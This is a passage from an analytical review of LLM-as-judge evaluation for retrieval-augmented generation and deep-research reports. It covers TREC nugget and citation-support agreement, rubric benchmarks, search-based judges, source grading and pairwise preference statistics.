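To test the system, NIST assessors graded 45 entries by hand. For 36 questions, they edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question, and then looked for them in the answers. For another 20 questions, they wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took two and a half hours per question. The fully automatic ranking of the entries had a tau of 0.887 with the ranking from edited nuggets, which means the two rankings put about 94% of pairs of entries in the same order. Its tau with the ranking from handwritten nuggets was 0.727, which means they agreed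 on about 86% of pairs.

Some of that difference comes from the smaller number of questions, because tau also falls, to 0.826, on a subset of 20 questions with edited nuggets. The rest may be due to anchoring, because assessors who start from the model's draft are likely to end up with something similar. The lower figure therefore better indicates how closely the automatic system matches people working independently.

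Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), which covers the first 21 questions, already reported substantial disagreement at this level. In the fuller analysis, the average tau within a single question was between 0.36 and 0.54, and Pradeep and colleagues consider their system inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. Agreement improved when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only looked for them in the answers, which raised the average tau on the main score from 0.49 to 0.66. This seems a sensible division of work, since people need to prepare the nuggets only once per question, while every new answer has to be checked against them.

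### The same nuggets, different scores

In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. Given the same edited nuggets, it marked 27% as fully present and 19% as partly present, while the assessors marked 36% and 7%. Since partial matches receive no credit, its stricter grading lowered the scores.

In 2025 the difference was reversed. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, four models drafted nuggets, GPT-4.1 merged the drafts, and NIST assessors edited the result. GPT-4.1 and the assessors then separately checked the answers for the edited nuggets. All 20 entries that the assessors graded by hand received higher scores from GPT-4.1, with an average of 0.34 compared with 0.25 from the assessors. The 2025 queries were also longer and more complex, so the change of model may not be the only reason for the reversal.

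The rankings agreed more closely than the scores. In the published figures, 171 of the 190 pairs of entries are in the same order, 14 are in the opposite order, and the rest are tied, which gives a tau of about 0.83. With nuggets that no person had edited, tau is about 0.76. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a system that writes nuggets as question-answer pairs, reached 0.73 against handwritten nuggets on a related TREC task. The same judge looked for both sets of nuggets, so that test measures only how well the system writes them.

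### Present but uncited

Nugget scores do not depend on citations, so an answer that contains every vital fact can get full marks without citing anything. This is a serious gap when readers are supposed to be able to check the sources.

One of the judges that Tran and colleagues built shows how far apart the two qualities can be. For each topic, GPT-4o mini wrote a checklist of five things that a good report should contain, then counted how many of them each report included. The resulting ranking of systems had a tau of 0.669 with a ranking by nugget coverage, but −0.048 with a ranking by citation support. A developer who chose a system by its checklist score would have learned nothing about its citations. (Both comparison rankings came mostly from another model judge, with few human labels, so the exact values are less certain than they look.)

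### Rubrics for long reports

A deep-research report may have to compare options, make a recommendation and follow formatting instructions. A rubric can cover all of these requirements, which don't fit easily into a list of facts. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, or about 26 per task. One person drafted the task and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The writers had strong technical backgrounds and worked on topics they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists.

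Each criterion in a rubric has a weight between −5 and 5. Weights of 4 and 5 are for things a report must do, and smaller positive weights are for things that improve it. Negative weights penalize likely mistakes, such as false statements or digressions. A criterion can require information the user didn't ask for but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects or costs of a medical treatment. A judge decides whether the report meets each criterion, and the weighted verdicts make up the score. The best deep-research tools of 2025 satisfied less than 68% of the rubrics on average.

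The most informative figures on how well judges and people agree on such verdicts come from finance. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three analysts with about ten years' experience and a panel of three model judges graded 4,052 combinations of a report and a criterion. The average kappa between a judge and an analyst was 0.69, slightly higher than the 0.62 between two analysts. A rater who always gives the most common opinion will agree with each person more often than two people with different quirks agree with each other, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that the judges were better than the analysts.

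The benchmark keeps only the criteria on which all the judges agree. The judges split on 616 items, and the analysts also split on 60% of those. Dropping such criteria makes the scores more repeatable, but it may also exclude the parts of a report that take the most judgement to grade.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied the same 931 criteria to reports from three research tools and agreed only moderately on individual criteria. *DRBench Pro* compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 verdicts. All three matched the labels more closely when they had two possible verdicts instead of three. The benchmark adopted the two-verdict scale, although some of that improvement is automatic because merging two verdicts removes a way to disagree.

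*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with five annotators approving 97.5% of a judge's scores for 254 criteria. However, the annotators saw each score and the judge's reasoning, and only had to say whether these were reasonable. People will accept many scores they wouldn't have given themselves, so this figure isn't comparable with the kappas above.

Some evaluations give the judge general guidelines for every report instead of task-specific criteria. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), experts and a judge each ranked three reports for each of 120 queries, with a reported exact match of 61.11%. That equals 220 out of 360, so it probably counts individual places in the rankings rather than whole rankings, since 61.11% of 120 would be 73.3. A judge that ranked at random would get a third of the places right on average.

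Even a judge that applied a rubric perfectly would miss anything the rubric's writers hadn't thought of. A report that lists a made-up side effect can still meet a criterion requiring it to mention side effects, and it loses points only if a negative criterion covers the error. Having a model write the rubric saves many hours of work, but Sharma and colleagues object that this is circular, because models then both set and apply the standard.

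### Judges that search the web

References, nuggets and rubrics must all be prepared before grading can start. Alternatively, the judge can look for evidence itself. An early system, FActScore (2023), split generated biographies into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) had a language model split a long answer into facts, search Google for each one and reason about the results.

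Badshah and colleagues propose SAGE, a system that grades short answers by searching repeatedly. The judge writes its first query from the question alone, so that the search isn't based on the assumption that the answer is right. It receives up to three search snippets, summarizes them, and notes whether they support or contradict the answer and what information is still missing. It then uses those notes to write the next query. After three rounds, it reads everything it has collected and gives a verdict of true or false with an explanation.

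When asked who sings the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, a model answered Erica Campbell. Judges without search accepted this answer, but with SAGE, the judge found sources that named Melonie Daniels and rejected it.

Badshah and colleagues also tested how much each part of the procedure contributes. The table gives kappa with the human majority when GPT-4o mini judged its own answers:

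| Evidence available to the judge | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Snippets from one search | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search, with a summary and notes | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search provides most of the improvement on HotpotQA and about half of it on AmbigQA. Without search, the judges' main error was accepting wrong answers. Across the six combinations of answering model and question set that people graded, the three-round judge averaged a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4 with a reference answer, so searching came close to replacing the reference. Each answer took about 27 seconds to judge and cost less than half a cent. These models are old, and newer ones may benefit less from search.

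The 0.91 also depended on the search engine. For the same judge and answers, it fell to 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily.

The group reviewed 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with people. In 32, the judge had accurate evidence but reasoned badly from it. In 23 it misunderstood the question, in 15 it hadn't found enough evidence, and in 13 it relied on its own knowledge and made up a justification. Conflicting evidence accounted for another 7. More searching would help with only some of these cases, and a fourth round made the results slightly worse.

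SAGE has no way to decide which sources to trust. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that if several pages repeat the same false claim, the judge can't discount them. This is a particular problem for search answers, because the judge may well find the same pages as the system it is grading. If SAGE had searched for hot-dog-eating technology journalists after Thomas Germain made up his championship, it would probably have found his page and graded Google's answer as correct.

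Pages written by language models could make this more common. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector, which flagged some as AI-generated. If such a page repeats another model's mistake, a judge that uses search could count it as independent confirmation.

### Grading the sources themselves

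The quality of a cited page is separate from whether it supports the claim. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades cited pages on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. Three concern the content: relevance to the query, factual accuracy and neutrality. The others are how recently the page was updated, whether it names an accountable author, whether its owner is identifiable, the site's reputation, and whether readers can reach the text without advertisements getting in the way.

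The group applied this to 3,996 pages that 12 systems returned for 100 queries. GPT-5 had the best sources overall and came first on six of the eight qualities. Gensee, a search tool for AI systems, found highly relevant pages, but their authors and sites scored lower for authority. Perplexity's Sonar Pro had the lowest score for neutrality, 3.62, compared with 4.55 for GPT-5.

The evidence that the judge can grade these qualities is thin. Two graduate students scored 45 pages, and Jin and colleagues used those same pages both to choose the examples in the judge's prompt and to measure its errors, which probably makes the errors smaller than they would be on new pages. They say that the judge stayed within half a point of the students on every quality, but in their table the average error is larger than that for ownership (0.54), relevance (0.56) and freshness (0.91). The error in a page's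 overall score was only 0.20, presumably because marks that were too high on some qualities offset marks that were too low on others.

The factual accuracy score needs particular care because the judge grades it from the text of the page. The judge can check whether the page cites evidence, but it has to rely on its own knowledge to recognise a false claim, so a well-presented page with invented references could score highly.

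## How often judges and human raters agree about support

The largest early comparison of a model judge with human raters on support comes from the TREC 2024 RAG Track. NIST assessors and the judge, GPT-4o, labelled the same sentences from 45 submissions, checking each against the first passage it cited. For 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch and produced 6,742 labels. For another 14, they saw GPT-4o's labels, which they could keep or change, and produced 4,165 more. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* reports that their labels matched GPT-4o's exactly 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they started from GPT-4o's labels.

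The from-scratch labels break down like this, as shares of all 6,742 sentences:

| | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: no support** | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
| **Assessor: partial** | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| **Assessor: full** | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| **Total** | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

The paper doesn't report kappa for these labels, but calculating it from the counts gives about 0.33. GPT-4o gave a higher label than the assessor on 31% of sentences and a lower one on 13%. With TREC's weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average label calculated from the counts is 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for the assessors.

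Most of the disagreements involve the middle label. GPT-4o and the assessor chose opposite ends of the scale on only 7% of sentences. If only full support counts as a pass, which removes the middle label, the two agree on 74% of sentences and kappa rises to 0.47. But GPT-4o still passes about a quarter of the sentences that the assessors failed, and fails about a quarter of those they passed.

GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures don't show how well a current judge would do. The study is still useful because it is large and its published details show where the disagreements came from.

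### Good rankings from poor labels

The assessors and GPT-4o agree much more closely when the same labels are used to rank whole submissions. Kendall's tau between their two rankings was above 0.79, which means that about nine in ten pairs of submissions were in the same order in both.

This is possible because a submission's score is an average over many sentences, around 150 of them here. On a single sentence, the gap between GPT-4o's mark and the assessor's has a standard deviation of about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the average over 150 sentences, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03 if the errors are independent. GPT-4o's marks are also 0.11 higher than the assessors' on average. Averaging over sentences doesn't remove that difference, but it only changes the ranking if it is larger for some submissions than for others. The submissions also varied widely in quality, with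 assessors' precision scores ranging from about 0.8 down to about 0.1, so an error of a few hundredths usually wasn't enough to swap two of them.

GPT-4o and the assessors sometimes disagreed about which of two close submissions was better. One group entered two versions of its system, neurag and neuragfix. The assessors gave neurag the higher precision, 0.644 to 0.569, and did so again on the other 14 topics, 0.735 to 0.666. GPT-4o put neuragfix very slightly ahead both times. If the assessors were right, a developer who used GPT-4o to choose between the two versions would have picked the worse one. Developers mostly want to know whether a small change helped, and a tau of 0.79 over 45 very different submissions is little evidence of how well GPT-4o can judge that.

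The published tau may be a bit low because of one submission, webis-manual. GPT-4o gave it a precision of 0.70, while the assessors gave it less than 0.15. The assessors' score probably leaves out most of the submission's text, because their table lists fewer than two sentences per answer and GPT-4o's lists about 14. This submission alone puts about 25 of the 990 pairs in the wrong order, which lowers tau by about 0.05.

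A study from the Allen Institute for AI shows most clearly how much agreement depends on the choice of systems. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts say which of several research reports they preferred, with ties allowed, and compared their choices with scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores matched the experts' choice 43% of the time for the two best systems, which were close in quality, and 84% of the time for the best and worst of the six systems. The experts also agreed with each other more often on the unequal pair, 73% of the time against 55%. The study measured overall preferences rather than judgments of support, but adding a bad system to the test can raise agreement in the same way for both.

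Averages can also agree when individual scores don't, because the errors cancel out. In Farinas and colleagues' test of the university chatbot, the judge's average score for groundedness was 1.67 out of 2 and the raters' was 1.63, but the judge's kappa with the raters was only 0.40.

### Who was right when they disagreed

When GPT-4o and an assessor disagree, either could be wrong, so the TREC organisers drew 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in total, and asked another person to label them from scratch. On the topics where the assessors had worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. On the other topics, the figures were 52% and 37%. The organisers took this as evidence that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people.

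One extra rater is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, especially since this rater also seems to have had generous standards and would tend to agree with a generous judge whether or not the judge was right. The extra rater rated half of the disputed sentences as fully supported, while the original assessors had rated 47% of them as unsupported.

The sample also contains only disagreements, so it leaves out any sentences where GPT-4o and the assessor agreed and were both wrong. This exaggerates the difference between them, because the extra rater can match at most one of them on each sentence. If all the labels they agreed on are right and the sampled disagreements are typical, the extra rater would match GPT-4o on about 78% of all from-scratch sentences and the assessors on about 70%. GPT-4o would still be ahead, but by 8 or 9 points instead of 20.

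The organisers also gave the disputed sentences to another model, Llama 3.1 405B, with the same prompt. It agreed with GPT-4o much more than the person did. On the from-scratch topics, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. This may only reflect similar tendencies in the two models, which both labelled about half of the sentences as partially supported.

What the re-check does establish is that the assessors' labels contain plenty of mistakes, so an agreement of 56% can't be read as GPT-4o being wrong 44% of the time. The organisers went through examples and found these errors:

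- GPT-4o confused terms with similar meanings, such as police and security specialists.
- GPT-4o sometimes overlooked part of a sentence, especially the end, and gave full support when the passage covered only the rest.
- GPT-4o gave partial support when the sentence and the passage had a theme in common but the passage didn't support anything in the sentence.
- GPT-4o gave only partial support to some sentences that deserved full support. One said that Taylor Swift had dated the 17-year-old Taylor Lautner when she was 20, which the passage confirms.
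- Assessors missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. One found no support for a sentence saying that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gives both ages.
- Assessors gave full support to sentences that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already knew about the subject. One did this for a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles.

In the table of labels, the most common disagreement is that GPT-4o chose partial support and the human assessor chose no support. This is consistent with GPT-4o's tendency to mistake shared themes for support.

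### Lenient judges and strict ones

Later studies use newer judges but far fewer human labels. In their main study, Hwang and colleagues let experts choose which claims in a report to check, and the experts and the judge often checked different claims. They then had 15 researchers assess 80 claims that the judge had also assessed, using the same excerpts from the cited papers. The researchers and the judge agreed on whether a claim was fully supported for 69% of the claims. They agreed on whether a single citation supported its claim in 75% of cases.

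In 85% of the disagreements about full support, or about 26% of all claims, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. If the researchers rejected half of the claims or fewer, the judge accepted more than half of those they rejected. Hwang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to one research tool, Elicit, whose claims the researchers found confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rises to 75% on claims and 81% on citations. But with only 80 claims, the original 69% could easily be off by 10 points in either direction.

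Other judges are stricter than the human raters they are compared with. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, studied answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro cited YouTube videos. They collected 11,943 claims and gave each one to three judges, along with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. Two annotators each labelled a separate sample of about 100 claims.

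| Judge | Agreement with annotator 1 | Agreement with annotator 2 | Claims judged unsupported, by subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 95.0% | 3.8% to 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 12.2% to 18.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.4% | 90.1% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that annotator 1 accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think it applied a stricter standard for exaggeration. This is plausible because it gave "overstated" as the reason for 60% to 66% of its rejections across the whole dataset. Grok was more lenient than annotator 1, accepting 14 claims that the annotator rejected and rejecting only 6 that the annotator accepted.

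All three judges agreed with people at least 80% of the time, yet GPT-5.2 reported two to three times as many unsupported claims as the others. The human labels can't really settle which figure is right. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello balanced both samples between claims that Gemini 3 Flash accepted and claims that it rejected. GPT-5.2's extra rejections are mostly among the more than 11,000 claims that Gemini accepted, and the annotators saw only about 100 of those claims.

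Some of this strictness comes from the prompt. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used for clinical quotes disagreed with one annotator on 6 of 70 cases and with the other on 8, and it gave the lower label all 14 times. That fits its rule of giving less credit in doubtful cases. At TREC, GPT-4o had no such rule and tended to choose partial support.

### Similar kappas, opposite errors

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers (2026) compared eight judges on one long report covering 25 subjects. They had edited about 60% of the report's claims to introduce errors, for example by changing a date, reversing cause and effect or linking to a page about something else. One edited claim calls a Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. For each of 624 pairs of a claim and a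 citation, the judges decided whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

On support, the judges' kappas with the gold labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and their F1 scores from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that the judge accepts. The confidence intervals for F1 all overlap, so the test doesn't show that any judge is better than the others at this task, even though the most expensive one costs 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

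The judges do differ in the kind of mistake they make. The text of the paper gives the highest and lowest false fail rates, and the remaining rates in this table follow from its F1 scores and kappas:

| Judge | Kappa | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.58 | 14% (71 of 509) | 18% (21 of 115) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.59 | 2% (12 of 509) | 47% (54 of 115) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 3% (15 of 509) | 32% (37 of 115) |

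GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have nearly the same kappa, but GPT-5.4-mini accepts six times as many bad citations as GPT-OSS-120B, which rejects nearly half of the good ones. If each judge's error rates stayed the same on a search engine whose citations were good 80% of the time, GPT-5.4-mini would rate 68% of the citations as good, and GPT-OSS-120B would rate 43% as good.

Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem on support is judges rejecting good citations rather than accepting bad ones. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite, and the gold labels in Leung's study may be part of the reason. Six models first labelled every pair, and then a human reviewer checked their labels and settled their disagreements. Two of the eight judges tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the six. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap doesn't drive their results on cost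 and quality. But a reviewer who sees six models give the same answer may not look very hard for a mistake, and any error that all six share would then count as correct. On the 115 support decisions where the models disagreed, each model matched the reviewer's final label only 43% to 67% of the time.

The group left about 40% of the benchmark's claims unedited, but only 18.4% of the pairs count as supported, so more than half of the unedited claims must have failed against their own citations. The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the edited claims, depending on the type of edit, but this doesn't necessarily show that they noticed the edits, because in many cases the page may not have supported the original claim either.

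### Why the figures are so far apart

The highest agreement with human raters in a large audit comes from GPT-4o mini, one of the weakest judges. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used it in *Verified Misguidance* to grade 761,495 citations from ten AI search models. They report kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between the judge and the majority vote of three annotators across five tasks, but four of those tasks involve classifying queries and sources. On whether the source supports the answer, kappa was 0.86, with 90.5% agreement on 200 citations.

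| Comparison | Items with human labels | Labels on the scale | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2024, from scratch | 6,742 | 3 | 56% | 0.33 |
| TREC 2024, edited | 4,165 | 3 | 72% | 0.57 |
| Hwang and colleagues, claims | 80 | 2 | 69% | not reported |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | 102 and 101 | 2 | 80% to 95% | not reported |
| Leung and colleagues, support | 624 | 2 | not reported | 0.58 to 0.70 |
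| Zhang and colleagues | 70 | 3 | 89% and 91% | 0.81 and 0.86 |
| Seo and colleagues, support | 200 | 5 | 90.5% | 0.86 |

GPT-4o mini is smaller and cheaper than the GPT-4o that TREC used, so model quality can't explain why it did so much better. The two models had different instructions. TREC's prompt told GPT-4o to check all the information in the sentence. Seo and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to find the sentence's main claim and treat incidental details as secondary, so a sentence with a minor unsupported detail could still count as supported. This removes many of the borderline cases on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, but it also makes the score less demanding. The study's headline figure, that 30.6% of citations distort their sources, counts only claims that are missing from the source or taken from the wrong context. Claims that contradict their source have a separate label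 and aren't included.

The gold labels were also better. Seo and colleagues took the majority vote of three people, which reduces the effect of careless mistakes like those single assessors made at TREC, and removed sentences too garbled or short to evaluate.

The number of labels seems to have a limited effect on agreement. Merging labels usually raises agreement a little. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of citations in Chinese legal research reports, kappa between the judge and an expert rises from 0.82 to 0.87 when the labels are converted to scores, because some labels, such as "minor omission" and "consistent", have the same score. At TREC, the effect depends on which labels one merges. Counting partial support as a fail raises kappa from 0.33 to 0.47, but counting it as a pass raises it only to 0.37. Zhang and colleagues got kappas above 0.8 with three labels much like TREC's.

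The difficulty of the material probably explains more of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' annotators compared a claim with a short quote that the model had picked out as evidence. TREC's assessors had to find the evidence themselves in a passage of 500 to 1,000 characters. They did this thousands of times, for sentences on broad questions with no single factual answer. The clinical test also used a newer judge, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the easier task.

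An uneven mix of labels can lower kappa even when raters hardly disagree. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts rated the same ten citations from one dataset of legal text. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was −0.07 because nearly all the labels were the same. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance but is less sensitive to rare labels, was 0.85. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for a judge that matched answers to a rubric on the trustworthiness of news articles. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, four points less than the judge in *Verified Misguidance*, but its kappa was 0.50, compared with 0.86 for the other judge.

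Researchers often avoid this problem by sampling roughly equal numbers of claims that the judge accepted and rejected. In the video audit, Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that annotator 2 found. This does not establish a false pass rate of zero, because annotator 2 saw only 50 claims that Gemini had accepted. Finding no mistakes among 50 is compatible with up to 6% of all accepted claims being unsupported. Gemini accepted about 95% of the claims in the full dataset, so it could have missed more unsupported claims than it caught.

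### Which people the judge agrees with

Agreement also depends on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested one judge, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's ratings had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The quality closest to support is consistency, which concerns whether the summary's facts match the article. For consistency, the correlation was 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 with the crowdworkers.

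The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well, so they weren't clicking at random. A single crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, so they were of little use for comparing systems. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, and the two groups also worked under different procedures. Still, a researcher who had only the crowdworkers' ratings would have concluded that the judge was worthless.

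People with more expertise don't always agree more with the judge. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to compare reports on questions in or near their field, chosen from an existing list, and on questions they wrote about topics they knew intimately. The judge and the experts agreed on which report had better citation recall 63% of the time for the listed questions and 53% of the time for the experts' own questions. They suggest that people with deep knowledge expect more from the evidence for a claim. That may be right, but with 60 comparisons in one set and 75 in the other, the 10-point difference could be due to chance.

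### When raters see the judge's label

At TREC, assessors agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of sentences when they didn't see its label first and 72% when they did. Kappa, again calculated from the published counts, rose from 0.33 to about 0.57. The two conditions used different topics, so easier topics could explain some of the increase. However, GPT-4o's labels were distributed similarly in both conditions, with 46% of sentences labelled fully supported in one and 49% in the other, so the topics probably weren't very different.

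The increase in agreement came mainly from sentences that GPT-4o and the assessor both marked as partially supported, which went from 11.9% to 18.7% of the total, and those both marked as fully supported, which went from 30.4% to 37.5%. The share that GPT-4o marked as fully supported and the assessor marked as unsupported barely changed, from 5.9% to 6.3%. The assessors seem to have accepted GPT-4o's label when they were in doubt and overruled it when they thought it was plainly wrong.

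Seeing GPT-4o's label first could have made the assessors' labels better or worse. An assessor who saw a label of full support may have reread the passage and found a line they had missed, or may have accepted the label without judging for themselves. Either way, the 72% doesn't measure how often GPT-4o and a person would reach the same conclusion separately, so the 56% is the figure to compare with other studies.

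Human raters also influence each other. SummEval's experts rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see each other's first-round scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle several raters and ordered scales). Researchers now use these expert ratings to test model judges.

Hwang and colleagues went back to 151 cases where experts and the judge disagreed about whether a passage in a report was relevant to the question. They showed the experts the judge's answer, with its reasoning if there was any, and let them keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. The experts kept their own answer about one time in six. They often switched to the judge's answer on questions from the existing list, but more often called the difference subjective on questions they had written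 themselves.

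## Choosing the better of two answers without opening the sources

In pairwise grading, a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People can vote on the same pairs, so it is easy to check how often the judge agrees with them.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used a typical prompt. It describes the judge as an expert in scientific literature, instructs it to assess both answers for "relevance, accuracy, clarity, and appropriate use of citations", and allows only "A" or "B" as a reply. One question in the study is how a model's size affects its performance in different languages when it works from retrieved documents. Both answers say that larger models generally do better, and both cite "Wei et al. 2023a". The judge sees the citations but not that paper or any other cited source. It may have learned something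 about the paper in training, but it can't check whether the paper supports the claim.

Evaluators usually have the model judge each pair twice, swapping the positions of the answers the second time. Picking the same answer both times shows a preference for that answer. If the judge replies "A" both times, it is choosing by position, and evaluators can count the pair as a tie.

Model judges are better at picking the stronger of two answers when they see both together than when they score each separately. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on deep-research reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench* and found that direct comparison was about 25 points more accurate. Much of that gap probably comes from ties, because the models gave so many reports an 80 or an 85, and a tie counted as a wrong answer.

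### From votes to a ranking

To rank many systems from pairwise votes, evaluators usually fit a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a strength $\beta$ and assumes that the chance of system $i$ beating system $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Software then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two systems that were never paired can still be compared through opponents they have in common. Most leaderboards convert the strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On one leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 1151 and GPT-4.1 had 1019, so o3 should win about 68% of the votes between them.

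The same model can show what voters like. One adds a term for some feature of the answers, such as the number of citations:

$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = (\beta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma\,(z_i - z_j)$$

Here $z$ is the amount of the feature in each answer. If $\gamma$ is positive, voters tend to choose the answer with more of the feature, even when the two systems are equally strong. This is a correlation, so voters may want something else that often appears with the feature.

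### More sources, fewer citations

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 20,832 votes on answers to scientific questions for *SciArena*, whose leaderboard has o3 at the top. In the main phase, 102 researchers voted, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Two models received the same 30 or so excerpts from papers, and each wrote an answer with citations. When a second expert from a similar field voted on 400 of the pairs, the two votes matched 82% of the time. The best model judge, o3, matched the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time on a test set without ties, where guessing would score 50%. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

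Hou and colleagues had four judges also vote on 12,249 of these comparisons, and examined which features of an answer were associated with winning. Their regression extends the statistical model above to account for differences in quality between AI models, and for differences between subjects and types of question. It estimates how much an answer's chance of winning changes when it leads its rival by one standard deviation on a feature, with the other features held equal.

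Two of the features sound alike. Citation count is the number of citations in the answer. Citation diversity measures how evenly they are spread over different sources:

$$\text{diversity} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites six papers once each scores 2.58. If it cites each of them twice, the count doubles but diversity stays at 2.58. If seven of the twelve citations go to one paper and the other five papers get one each, diversity falls to about 1.95.

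The table gives the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points:

| | Citation diversity | Citation count | Length | Content the rival lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

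(n.s. = not statistically significant)

The researchers preferred answers that drew on more sources but had fewer citations overall. For example, they would prefer an answer that cites six papers once each to one that cites the same six twice each. The evidence for the preference for more sources is weaker than for fewer citations, because the confidence interval for diversity (+0.1 to +3.5) nearly includes zero.

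All four judges favoured diversity more strongly than the researchers did. This may be partly because human votes are noisier, which would shrink every effect in the first row. But noise can't explain the disagreements over length and citation count. Three judges strongly favoured longer answers, while the researchers had no clear preference. Skywork-Critic, the only judge trained specifically to compare answers, had no preference on length but penalized extra citations far more than the researchers did. Switching judges would therefore change which citation style wins.

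Zhao and colleagues' own analysis found a slight preference for more citations (a $\gamma$ of +0.039), which seems to contradict Hou and colleagues' figure of −3.5 points. However, the two analyses control for different variables. Answers with more citations usually cite more sources too. Hou and colleagues account for the number of sources separately, so their figure mostly reflects the effect of repeating citations.

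### Noticing bad references

People who voted on these answers could open the cited papers, although nobody recorded how often they did. Hou and colleagues also looked at 169 pairs of answers from another dataset, ResearchQA, which have numbered citations and a list of references at the end. In some answers, the citations and the list don't match. For example, a "[7]" in the text may have no entry in the list. Raters with doctoral-level training were 10 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation increase in such mismatches. The model judges showed no comparable penalty, even though the mismatches can be found without opening any sources.

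The judges did react when Hou and colleagues altered only the reference list in one answer of each pair. Scrambled titles, impossible future years and wrong past years each made the judges choose that answer less often, by 6 to 20 points. Oddly, every judge penalized wrong past years more than future ones. The judges may have learned some of the real dates, or they may favor references that look newer.

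An answer lost only 2 to 4 points when its links were swapped so that each title led to a different paper, and the loss was statistically significant for only two of the judges. This is the most serious of the four changes for a search answer, because readers who click a citation land on the wrong page, and it is also the hardest to notice without clicking.

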